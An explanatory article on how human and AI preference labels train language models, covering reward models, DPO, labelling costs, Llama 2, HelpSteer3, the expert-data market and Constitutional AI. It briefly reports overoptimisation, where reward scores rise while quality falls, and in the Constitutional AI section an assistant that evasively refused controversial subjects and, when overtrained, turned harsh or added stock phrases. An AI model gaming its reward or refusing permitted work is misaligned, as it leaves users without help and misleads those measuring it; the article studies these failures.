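# Human preference data and AI feedback in aligning language models: what people still need to supply

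## How preference labels train and test a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its first and longest stage of training, pretraining, uses text from the internet. After pretraining alone, a model continues a text rather than answering it, so developers add further stages, together called post-training. One of these stages uses labels that record which of two answers was judged better. People provide the labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and another language model provides them in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The rest of the training loop is the same. AI labels are much cheaper and faster to collect, but they have their own errors, and researchers disagree about how much of the work people still need to do.

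The RLHF Book, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, shows the effect of post-training with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with Jeb Bush, John McCain and a list of dated news items. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, answered in two sentences and stopped. A program can check some qualities of an answer, such as whether a sum is correct or whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. Preference labels matter most for qualities that no program can check, such as tact, clarity and good advice.

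### One comparison, from prompt to label

A comparison consists of one prompt, two answers and a label saying which answer is better. Anthropic-HH, a widely used public dataset of human comparisons, includes a conversation about ideas for dates. The user says board games are a great idea and asks whether there are "any others" to recommend. Answer A suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. Answer B goes back to board games and offers to design a custom one. The labeller chose B. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed a sample of the dataset in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* and count this label as a plain mistake. "Any others" could mean other board games, but B doesn't name any of those either.

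Labellers often mark their choice on a scale, such as a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". An eight-point scale has no midpoint, so it rules out ties. Training usually uses only which answer the labeller preferred, not how strongly. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the "chosen" answer only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong. Labellers compare answers rather than write their own because it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one.

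### From labels to a score

A training algorithm needs a number for each answer, and a comparison supplies only an ordering. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns every answer a hidden score r and makes the chance of one answer beating another depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose that A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so people choose A about 73% of the time and B about 27%. The label for B in the dating conversation is consistent with these invented scores, since about 27 in every 100 labels would favor B. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same percentages because the formula uses only the difference between scores. A score therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to the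 same prompt.

A reward model is a language model that outputs such a score. Developers take a model that can already follow instructions, add a small layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and answer into one number, and train it on comparisons. For each comparison they compute a loss, −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and adjust the model's weights to reduce the average loss. The table gives the loss for a few gaps between the two scores.

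| Score gap, A minus B | Chance that people choose A | Loss if the label is A | Loss if the label is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

When a label favours B, the loss and the resulting adjustment are larger the more confidently the reward model has scored A above B. If 100 people labelled this one pair and 73 chose A, the average loss would be lowest when A's score exceeded B's by log(73/27), which is almost exactly 1. Real datasets have far fewer labels per pair, so the reward model has to apply what it learned from other prompts and answers.

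In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) question why the formula should yield usable scores from sparse preference data. Statisticians developed it for matches between players who each face many others, but a given answer to a given prompt is compared with very few. Their objection is to the justification for the method, which often works well as an approximation and which the RLHF Book treats as the standard choice. Even with more data, the formula can't distinguish a pair of answers between which everyone is indifferent from a pair on which half the people feel strongly one way and half the other, because the score gap is zero in both cases.

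### From the score to a trained model

In the reinforcement learning stage the language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers do not let it chase the score alone. They maximise

average reward − β × drift

where drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model in training and the model it started from. To compute it, take an answer that the model now gives, divide its present probability by its probability under the starting model, take the logarithm, and average over many answers. The number β sets the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring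 answers. With too weak a penalty the score can go on rising while real quality falls, a failure known as overoptimisation.

The best solution to this trade-off makes each answer's new probability proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). Suppose that A and B are the only possible answers to the dating prompt, that the starting model gives each half the time, and that A scores 1 higher than B. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 73% of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer it. With β = 0.5 the figure is 88%, and with β = 0.1 it is above 99.99%. A modest majority among labellers can therefore lead the model to give one answer almost every time if the developer picks a small β.

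Rafailov and colleagues then turned the same equation round. If the best model follows from the reward, the reward also follows from the model:

r(answer) = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term takes a great deal of computation, but it is identical for both answers to a prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their scores, so the term cancels, and the rest of the score can go straight into the loss given above. In this method, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train the language model itself on the comparisons, with no separate reward model, and the model writes no answers during training. With β = 0.1, a score gap of 1 requires the log-ratio of the chosen answer to exceed that of the rejected answer by 10. Spread evenly over two answers of 200 tokens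 each, this changes each token's probability by about 2.5%, up in the chosen answer and down in the rejected one.

In the original experiments, on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning. The RLHF Book cites several later comparisons in which reinforcement learning did slightly better. It also describes a side effect of DPO. Because the loss depends only on the margin between the two answers, training often lowers the probability of both, and lowers the rejected one's more. The lost probability moves to other answers, possibly ones that nobody has compared. Developers still use DPO widely because it is simple and needs little compute.

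*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that made RLHF standard. A team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers they had written. The team then fitted a reward model to the contractors' rankings of model outputs on 33,000 prompts and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. The contractors preferred the output of the resulting InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to that of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. The reward model did all the scoring during reinforcement learning, so most of the judgements used in training already came from a model. In RLAIF, a model also supplies the comparisons used to train the reward model.

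### Why old comparisons go stale

Suppose an early model often rambles and misses the question, and labellers compare its answers. The reward model trained on those labels becomes good at spotting rambling. After a round of training, the model rambles less, and its answers now differ in other ways, such as a condescending tone or a confident error in one detail. The old comparisons contain little information about these differences. Researchers therefore want comparisons to be on-policy, meaning that the answers come from the model in training or a close predecessor. In reinforcement learning proper, the term refers only to the most recent version of the model. Lambert considers on-policy data particularly important for RLHF but concedes that there is little public documentation of this.

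This requirement makes labelling a recurring expense. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 generations. After each release, the team sampled new conversations, had annotators compare answers, refitted the reward models, trained the next chat model and tested it. In week-long controlled trials, seven of the eight models released after the public launch raised user engagement. The trials compared whole models, so they do not show how much of the gain came from fresh comparisons. One practical reason for small, repeated steps, according to the paper, is that too large a step against one set of reward models risks overfitting to them.

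Evidence from two open models suggests that the answers in a preference pair need not come from the model being trained. According to the RLHF Book, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both released in 2025, took all their chosen answers from one model with 32 billion parameters and all their rejected answers from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion. The larger model's answer is always labelled as the better one, so nobody has to read the pair. This approach, called Delta Learning, is based on the idea that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than where they come from. *Llama 2*, Meta's report on its 2023 chat models, similarly found that the reward model's accuracy on clearly distinct answers mattered most for improving the chat model. Crude contrasts may be enough to teach general quality, while on-policy pairs, which the model in training generates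 itself, may become worthwhile once the remaining faults are subtle, but these results do not establish this.

Comparisons can also become outdated even when the model stays the same, because a label records what one person preferred on one day, and norms and individual tastes shift. Yeh and colleagues list this drift among the problems of human feedback.

### How an AI judge produces the same label

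An AI judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to say which answer is better, or how good an answer is. A well-known prompt, written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, contains the user's question and both answers and tells the judge to compare them impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and similar criteria. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with a code for A, B or a tie. A script stores this code in place of a human labeller's choice. Later steps need no changes, because the Bradley-Terry loss and DPO work the same way whether a label comes from a person or a model.

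The judge can also rate answers one at a time, after which a program pairs the highest-rated answer to each prompt with a lower-rated one, as in the UltraFeedback dataset. It can follow a written set of principles, as in Constitutional AI. The reinforcement learning algorithm can also use the judge's scores directly, without any comparison between answers. According to the RLHF Book, though, judges of this kind have tended to score lower than ordinary reward models on tests of reward-model accuracy.

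The MT-Bench prompt tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, because these can bias a language model's verdicts. Setting the judge's sampling temperature to zero, so that it always picks its most probable wording, makes its verdicts more repeatable but does not remove any bias. Manning, the book's publisher, describes human data as high in noise and low in bias, and synthetic preference data as the reverse. Noise here is error that averages out over many labels, while bias is error that stays in the same direction however many labels one collects. Manning's description is a useful rule of thumb, but it presupposes some standard against which to measure the bias.

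### What the labels are meant to reproduce

That standard is the target distribution: the judgements that a chosen group of people would give on a chosen range of prompts and answers. To define one, a developer has to fix

- the prompts x, and how often each kind occurs;
- the answers, meaning which models or writers produce the pairs under comparison;
- the people whose judgement counts, with the question they are to answer;
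- for each prompt and pair, the probability p*(A preferred to B | x) that a person drawn at random from that group prefers A.

The developer chooses the first three, and the fourth is then a fact about the world that the developer can estimate from labels. A label from a person in the right group is one draw from p*, while an AI label is a draw from the judge's own distribution. That distribution may be close to p* or far from it, and AI labels alone cannot show which, however many the developer collects.

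Two of the projects above show how much these choices matter. For InstructGPT, the prompts were mostly English requests to OpenAI's API, the answers came from OpenAI's own models, and the 40 contractors judged them. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the method aligned the model with the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the labellers and researchers, rather than with human values more broadly. For Meta's characters, the prompts came from social chat, and annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were. Both teams fitted reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula, but a highly engaging answer need not be the most accurate or useful one, so a reward model that worked well for one project could work badly for the other.

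The definition also limits how high accuracy scores can be. Where p* is 73%, a reward model that estimated p* exactly and always predicted the more popular answer would still mispredict 27 of every 100 labels. An accuracy of 73% is therefore the best possible on such pairs, but it would be poor on pairs where nearly everyone agrees. Published accuracies mean little without a measure of how much people agree on the same material.

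### The three jobs of a human label

Human labels can supply most of the comparisons used to train a reward model, or to train the language model directly with DPO, as they did for InstructGPT's reward model. This requires many labels and, where on-policy data matter, new ones as the language model changes. *Llama 2* (2023) reported that more comparisons and larger reward models generally improved reward model accuracy, with no sign yet of a plateau.

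A developer can use a small set of human labels as a seed to generate or calibrate a much larger number of AI labels, for instance by trying several judge prompts and keeping the one that agrees best with the human labels. Each human label then influences thousands of AI labels, as does each systematic mistake in the seed set. Choosing the seed set's prompts and labellers carefully is therefore more important than taking the same care over any single item of bulk data.

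Some human labels are kept out of training and used only to audit the reward model, the AI judge or the finished model. The Llama 2 team held back 1,000 examples from each batch of human comparisons for this purpose. A random sample of that size is enough to estimate an accuracy of around 65% to within about 3 percentage points, however large the training set is, so the cost of an audit need not grow with the cost of training.

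The same label cannot do both the first and last of these jobs, because a model that has trained on a comparison may get it right from memory. The jobs also need different data. Training pairs can come from any source that improves the model, such as the 32-billion against 0.6-billion pairs. An audit set has to draw its prompts, answers and people from the target distribution, or it measures the wrong thing. How far AI feedback can replace people may therefore differ from job to job.

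Lambert notes that outsiders do not know the balance of human and AI preference data behind the leading laboratories' latest models. There are three competing views about the roles of the two. The first is that human judgements are the scarce ingredient. In support of this, the RLHF Book reports that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The second is that AI feedback can replace most human labels, because models of roughly GPT-4's ability or better, the threshold Lambert identifies in *Lecture 7*, can now supervise training data faster and at a fraction of the price. The third is that people should define the target and check the result while AI judges provide most of the labels, with comparisons routed as Manning describes, so that hard or sensitive ones go to a person and the rest to a machine.

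## The case that human preference data is the scarce ingredient

An ingredient is scarce, in the sense that matters here, when its supply limits the result. If human comparisons are scarce, a developer with more computing power and more AI labels, but no more human labels, would gain little. Academic researchers, model developers and companies that sell human data have each defended parts of this view. Put together, it makes four claims:

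1. The aim of preference training is to match human judgement, so the signal has to start with people.
2. An AI judge reuses judgements that it absorbed from people during training and adds none of its own.
3. Good human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and they go stale.
4. The leading laboratories, which have the best AI judges, keep paying for human labels anyway.

### Why the signal has to start with people

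The target distribution describes what certain people would prefer, and the only direct way to find that out is to ask them. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, for instance, that no program can check the creativity, pace and plot of a story. Lambert similarly explains that people collect preference data because nobody knows how to write human values down as a formula for training to optimise.

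People can supply this signal in several forms. Meta's experience with *Llama 2* suggests that comparisons might deserve priority over example answers, because a person who can no longer write a better answer than the model may still be able to choose the better of two. The team first fine-tuned the model on example answers and stopped after annotators had written 27,540. When team members examined 180 examples, they found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often competitive with the annotators' own, so they put more of the annotation effort into comparisons.

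The claim that people are the only source of the alignment target is close to true by definition, but it doesn't establish how much human data is needed. If 1,000 careful labels were enough to define a target, the labels would not be scarce, even though only people could supply them. Nor does the claim show that people must supply comparisons in particular, since a written principle or a corrected answer also conveys human judgement.

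### Whether AI feedback only recycles human judgement

What an AI judge has learned about people's preferences comes from text that people wrote and, usually, from comparisons that people labelled. A result in information theory, the data processing inequality, gives the argument a precise form. Let T stand for the target distribution, D for all the human-made material that shaped the judge, and L for the labels that the judge produces. If the judge has no contact with the target group except through D, then

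I(T; L) ≤ I(T; D)

where I(X; Y), the mutual information, measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. However many labels the judge produces, together they hold no more information about the target than D did. A fresh label from a member of the target group is a new observation of T and can add to the total.

Mercor, which makes its money selling training data made by professionals, calls it generally accepted on its *synthetic data* page that synthetic data alone cannot take a model beyond the current frontier, because a model trained on such data picks up the errors and quirks of the model that produced it. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, who built a large open dataset of human comparisons, argue more narrowly that GPT-4's accuracy as a judge limits the quality of UltraFeedback and similar datasets, which took their labels from GPT-4. On RewardBench, a test of how often a scorer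 picks the better answer in a pair, GPT-4 reached 86.0%, while the top reward models exceeded 95%.

That gap is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues themselves consider RewardBench unfit for comparing strong reward models, because formatting reveals some of the right answers and the benchmark's makers used GPT-4 to decide others. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and a better judge would raise the limit.

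The inequality is sound, but it only sets an upper limit on the total and doesn't show that anyone is near it. D includes a large share of the public internet, where people review, correct, edit and argue over one another's writing. No developer has extracted all the information about human preferences in that material, and a judge that applies some of it to a new pair of answers produces a label that did not exist before. In the dating conversation described earlier, the user asked for "any others", and the human labeller chose an answer that offered no other ideas. An AI judge could plausibly have avoided that mistake by applying a standard it had already learned, without new information about human preferences.

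Ordinary RLHF also reuses human judgement, since its reward model scores answers that no annotator has seen. Those scores add no information about people's preferences beyond what the reward model learned in training. An objection to reusing judgement at all would therefore apply to RLHF as much as to RLAIF.

Mercor's claim about the frontier also doesn't account for Lambert's point in *Lecture 8* that judging an answer is easier than writing one, for models as well as people. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question well 30% of the time, and a judge shown one good and one bad answer picks the good one 80% of the time. If the model writes two answers to each question, both will be good 9% of the time and exactly one will be good 42% of the time. The judge will then pick a good answer in 9% + 0.8 × 42%, or about 43%, of cases. Training the model towards the chosen answers can raise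 its success rate above 30% without any person labelling them.

The result depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge picks at random, 30% of the chosen answers are good and training doesn't improve the model. If confident errors mislead the judge so that it picks a good answer over a bad one only 40% of the time, about 26% of the chosen answers are good and training makes the model worse.

A related worry is that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose variety, with rare facts and styles disappearing first. Lambert calls this worry outdated because the loss mostly happens when a single model trains on its own unfiltered output. But one of the remedies he lists is mixing in human data.

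Reuse fails when the training material has little bearing on the question. The users of a product launched last month may want something that nobody has written about, and some groups write little online. Readers may also react to a new model's mannerisms in ways that older text doesn't reveal. It is less clear whether reuse fails in specialist fields. In 2025, Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence on how well language models playing specialists could match real specialists' preferences. The strict form of the recycling argument is therefore too strong, but it does show when a developer has to collect new preferences from people.

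### What a contract for human comparisons involves

Lambert, who commissioned human data while working at Hugging Face, says vendors can organise only so many capable labellers at once, so they usually give priority to large budgets and well-known customers. New customers may have to wait, and work in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, must be booked weeks ahead.

Buyer and vendor then agree on instructions, which can run to many pages of priorities and difficult cases. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT were among the first to become public. They told labellers how to rank answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Laboratories normally keep their instructions private, although the instructions determine much of what the labels mean.

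A small contract costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks, with a delivery each week. The first deliveries are mainly for calibration. The buyer checks the labels, often throwing many of them away, and the two sides narrow the goals and the method. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model.

The buyer needs a working training pipeline before the first delivery, because the answers being compared should come from its current models and each batch should inform the next. A team without one may spend the last weeks collecting comparisons between answers from models it has little confidence in. Postponing is also difficult, because vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that were never used to train a final model.

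He estimates that a human preference label costs from $1 to more than $10, and an AI label less than $0.01. At $10 each, 50,000 human labels cost $500,000, while the same number of AI labels would cost less than $500. The gap tends to widen because human labour costs stay roughly flat while the price of a given level of model performance keeps falling.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) describes an "inherent cost/quality tradeoff" in human feedback and classes it as a fundamental problem, which better practice could ease but not remove. For instance, a team with a fixed budget that wants labels on long conversations has to accept fewer labels or hastier ones. Disagreement raises the cost further. Early RLHF projects reported agreement rates between 63% and 77%, both among annotators and between annotators and researchers.

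Suppose again that 73% of people prefer answer A. A single label favors A 73% of the time, the majority of three labels 82%, and the majority of five 87%. Buying five labels instead of one costs five times as much and raises the rate by 14 percentage points.

Paying labellers per item also gives them a reason to rush, and Casper and colleagues warned that workers increasingly use chatbots for such tasks. A developer might then unknowingly pay human rates for AI feedback.

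Human labels are expensive, but their cost supports the case that they are the scarce ingredient only if substitutes work noticeably worse. Buyers usually look for substitutes when an input is expensive, and Lambert reports that many new teams do so, using AI feedback or ready-made reward models.

### Llama 2's repeated rounds

Although it dates from 2023, Llama 2 remains one of the best-documented examples of large-scale preference collection. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and rated how much better their choice was on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches, 14 in all by Lambert's account, and used them to train five successive versions of the chat model. At Lambert's later prices, that many human labels would cost at least $1.4 million, and about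 $14 million at $10 each, while AI labels would cost less than $15,000.

The team gathered new comparisons before each version to keep the data on-policy, but kept the older ones. It also trained on comparisons from public datasets, many of them about answers from other models or posts in online forums, and saw no sign that these did harm. Comparisons of text that the current model did not write can apparently still have some value.

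The report also includes an early test of human labels against an AI judge. Meta's reward model matched the annotators' choice on 63.2% of held-out helpfulness comparisons, and GPT-4 matched it on 58.6%. On safety comparisons, the figures were 64.5% and 58.1%. The human labels gave Meta an advantage of about five or six points, though part of this may reflect familiarity with Meta's annotators and guidelines, because GPT-4 received only a one-line request to choose the better answer. Both models' scores look low partly because many pairs were close. Meta's helpfulness reward model reached 80.7% where annotators had called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% where they saw almost no difference.

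### HelpSteer3-Preference, an open example

Commercial developers rarely publish their comparisons or explain how they collected them. HelpSteer3-Preference, which NVIDIA released in 2025, is an exception and one of the largest recent sets. It contains 40,476 comparisons, with 18,638 on general requests, 8,857 on code, 8,063 in languages other than English, and 4,918 on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The prompts came from two public collections of real chatbot conversations. Wang and colleagues generated the answers with 17 models, and each comparison pairs answers from two different models.

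More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Annotators needed a relevant degree to label scientific questions, software engineering experience to label code, and fluency to label other languages. Three to five people independently judged each pair of responses. They chose one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked neither response as valid, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but not use language models.

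The researchers then dropped every pair that anyone had marked as having no valid answer. For each remaining pair, they kept the three grades closest to one another and removed the pair if those three differed by more than two points. They used the average of the three grades, rounded to a whole number, as the label. They published pairs with a label of zero as ties but did not train on them.

Agreement on the finished dataset is high, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Careful recruitment probably helped, but the researchers had already removed outlying grades and the most disputed pairs, so the score is weak evidence of how often 6,400 people agree on a typical pair.

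The dataset also allows a rough check on Lambert's prices. An average item, including the conversation and both answers, is about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, and takes about four minutes to read. Dagens PS, a Swedish business news site, reports that, according to Mercor, people who train AI systems earn an average of $31 an hour and Mercor's experts average $111. At those rates, four minutes of reading costs between $2 and $7.40. If three to five people read each pair, the reading costs between $6 and $37, before fact-checking and the vendor's margin.

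To test how useful the labels were, Wang and colleagues trained reward models, all starting from Llama 3.3 70B, on their own data and on earlier datasets. They evaluated the models on RM-Bench, which includes pairs in which the worse answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, and on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Scores on both benchmarks are the percentage of pairs judged correctly.

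| Training data | Who supplied the labels | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, languages other than English | People | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer3, general, science and code | People | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3, all parts | People | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | People | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| INF-ORM-Preference | People and AI | 76.3 | 66.9 |
| Skywork-Preference | People and AI | 73.6 | 64.9 |

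The datasets with only human labels do better than the others, as the scarcity view predicts. But they also differ in their prompts, answers and size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labeller. Isolating it would have required AI labels on the same pairs.

The results give little support to the idea that the quantity of preference data is the limit. A reward model trained on only the 8,063 comparisons in languages other than English scored higher on RM-Bench than one trained on all 40,476. Wang and colleagues found that it was also less affected by answer length than a model trained on the English comparisons. When they paired a concise correct answer with a long incorrect answer instead of a short incorrect one, its accuracy fell by 6.4 points, while the English-trained model's fell by 24.8.

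Training only on the code comparisons gave poor results on coding tests, including a score of 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions. The annotators had considered comments and style as well as correctness, while the tests counted only correctness, which Wang and colleagues suggest is a likely reason for the poor results. The labels may still have been good evidence of what programmers prefer.

The researchers also used the reward models to train Llama 3.3 70B itself. Its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the reward model trained on the English parts. It rose to only 69.8 with the reward model trained on other languages, which had done best on RM-Bench. The English reward model also led to the best score on MT-Bench, but GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers there, so NVIDIA's evidence for the value of human comparisons relies partly on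 an AI judge.

### What the market for expert labour shows

No experiment has tested the scarcity view directly, so its supporters often point to what developers do. According to Lambert, "frontier labs treat human preference data as a competitive moat", meaning an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that data from human specialists must be worth having, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire them to annotate data even though these companies have the strongest models.

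Lambert cautions that the advantage may come more from knowing which prompts real users send, or from signals users give without being asked, than from purchased comparisons. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's terms of use can restrict commercial use of datasets labelled by GPT-4. This gives other companies a legal reason to prefer human labels, which may explain some of the demand for them, but it cannot explain why OpenAI itself hires specialists.

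An analyst at PitchBook, a financial data company, estimates that the industry is worth at least $17 billion, according to Gold's CNN report *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (February 2026). Most of the detailed figures are about Mercor and come from Mercor, which benefits if buyers and investors believe that experts are in short supply. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold that annualised revenue exceeded $500 million and that the company was paying experts more than $1 million a day. By August it was paying 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

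Accounts of Mercor's growth differ. The Turkish news site bianet reports annualised gross revenue of about $2 billion in June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier. Dagens PS puts the earlier figure at $1 billion. Foody's own number for roughly the same month differs from both, and the three may not measure the same thing. At $4 million a day, payments to contractors would reach nearly $1.5 billion a year, so most of the gross revenue probably goes to them. Foody also says that demand is three to four times what Mercor can supply, but the only source for this claim is Mercor, the seller.

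None of these figures separates comparisons from other work, and descriptions of the work suggest that comparisons are not the main product. According to Dagens PS, Mercor's experts write medical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answers. The doctor in Gold's report asks questions as a patient or physician might, and steps in when an answer is misleading or unsafe. Experts like her grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria they write with others in their field.

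*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a former journalist it calls Katya. On her first project for Mercor, several hundred people invented questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours. The project suddenly stopped two days after she began, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later.

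According to 凤凰网, the work changed because chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much practical use. Coding was an exception because a computer can test whether a program runs, so a model can improve by trial and error. AI companies therefore set out to create comparable tests for other professions and have paid experts a total of billions of dollars to write down what good work consists of.

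This spending is good evidence that developers still need human expertise, but weaker evidence that they need more comparisons. A comparison covers one pair of answers and loses value as the model changes. A rubric describes the task, so a grader, which can itself be a model, can apply it to any number of answers from later models. Lambert classes rubrics as a form of AI feedback in his lecture on synthetic data. Some of the spending that supporters cite as evidence of a shortage of human labels therefore pays for the materials that make AI labels usable.

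Expert work can also lose its value quickly. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Mercor's competitor Surge AI, said he wrote problems that he believed no model would solve for two years, according to Dagens PS. The latest version of ChatGPT answered them in half an hour. If hard problems lose their value that quickly, developers will keep needing experts, but more to write new problems than to judge pairs of answers.

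Written criteria work less well where people's tastes differ. Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. Foody told Gold that the work was hard because people disagree about what is funny, and that it needed people who understood the humour of particular places. A few experts cannot settle such a question by writing better criteria, because the answer depends on the reactions of many different people.

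Companies also pay for plain human comparisons, though mainly to evaluate models. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, shows users two models' answers and asks which they prefer. Lambert reports that its annualised revenue reached about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of when it started selling such tests to companies. These customers want to know which model people prefer, which an AI judge can only predict.

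## The case that AI feedback can replace most human labels

An AI judge can only predict what people would prefer, but that may be enough for training, since RLHF already relies on a reward model's predictions. Supporters of AI feedback argue that general-purpose language models can now make these predictions cheaply, without weeks of contracting and labelling, and that their advantage over human labelling will grow as models improve.

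Speed matters most when a developer changes how it wants a model to behave. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic's crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that" when labelling harmful conversations. The model trained on those labels often refused to discuss controversial subjects. Anthropic then decided it wanted a model that explained its objections, but its existing labels still favoured evasion. Correcting them would have meant paying people to relabel the pairs. With an AI judge, a developer can edit a sentence in the judge's instructions and rerun the labelling.

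Consistency is a less certain advantage of AI feedback. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* describes models at or above GPT-4's level as far more robust and consistent judges than earlier models. But *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that both people and AI rate answers in ways that disagree with their direct choices between them. This happened in 60% of comparisons. A judge that gives the same verdict each time it receives the same prompt may still reverse it when the form of the question changes.

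### Constitutional AI, step by step

Bai and colleagues coined the term RLAIF in Constitutional AI, where they tried to train a harmless assistant without any human labels about harm. They first tested models as labellers on 438 pairs of answers, about half of them written to be difficult. Larger models picked the better answer more often, especially when they reasoned first. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

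The training began with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. It was then given a written instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it replied that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When instructed to remove the harmful content, it rewrote the answer to advise the user against hacking.

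Each such pair of critique and revision instructions formed a principle. The team wrote 16 principles, drew one at random for each revision, and had the model revise each answer four times. It did this for 182,831 prompts, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a model. The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful, and large models did almost as well when they skipped the critique.

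In the next stage, a model took over labelling harm. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model received the conversation, the answers marked A and B, and one of 16 principles for comparing them. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The team used the probabilities that the feedback model assigned to A and B as the label, so a pair could have a label of 0.8 in favour of A.

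A label of this kind changes the reward model's loss. If q is the probability given to A and d is A's score minus B's, the loss for the pair is

−q × log sigmoid(d) − (1 − q) × log sigmoid(−d)

and it is lowest when d = log(q / (1 − q)). A label of 0.8 therefore asks for a gap of about 1.4, and a label of 0.99 for a gap of 4.6. A plain "A" corresponds to q = 1 and always rewards a larger gap. Bai and colleagues got much better results from the graded labels. When they let the feedback model reason before choosing, it usually committed itself to one answer, with a probability close to 0 or 1. They restricted these labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, which limits the ideal gap to about 0.4. Without a restriction, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

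Bai and colleagues still relied on people for helpfulness labels. They trained the reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people supplied about 43% of the comparisons. People had also labelled the data used to train the original helpful model and written the principles, the worked examples and many of the harmful prompts. The team said its long-term aim was to make human supervision more effective rather than to remove it.

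Crowdworkers then compared the finished models in about 18,400 trials. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the RLAIF assistant less harmful than assistants trained entirely on human labels, and it was almost never evasive. However, the team had told these crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasion, while the people who supplied the earlier harm labels had no such instruction. The result is good evidence that a developer can reach a new target quickly by writing it down, but weaker evidence that an AI judge beats people who have the same instructions.

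Too much training also made the assistant harsh or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, but a person had to notice the problem first.

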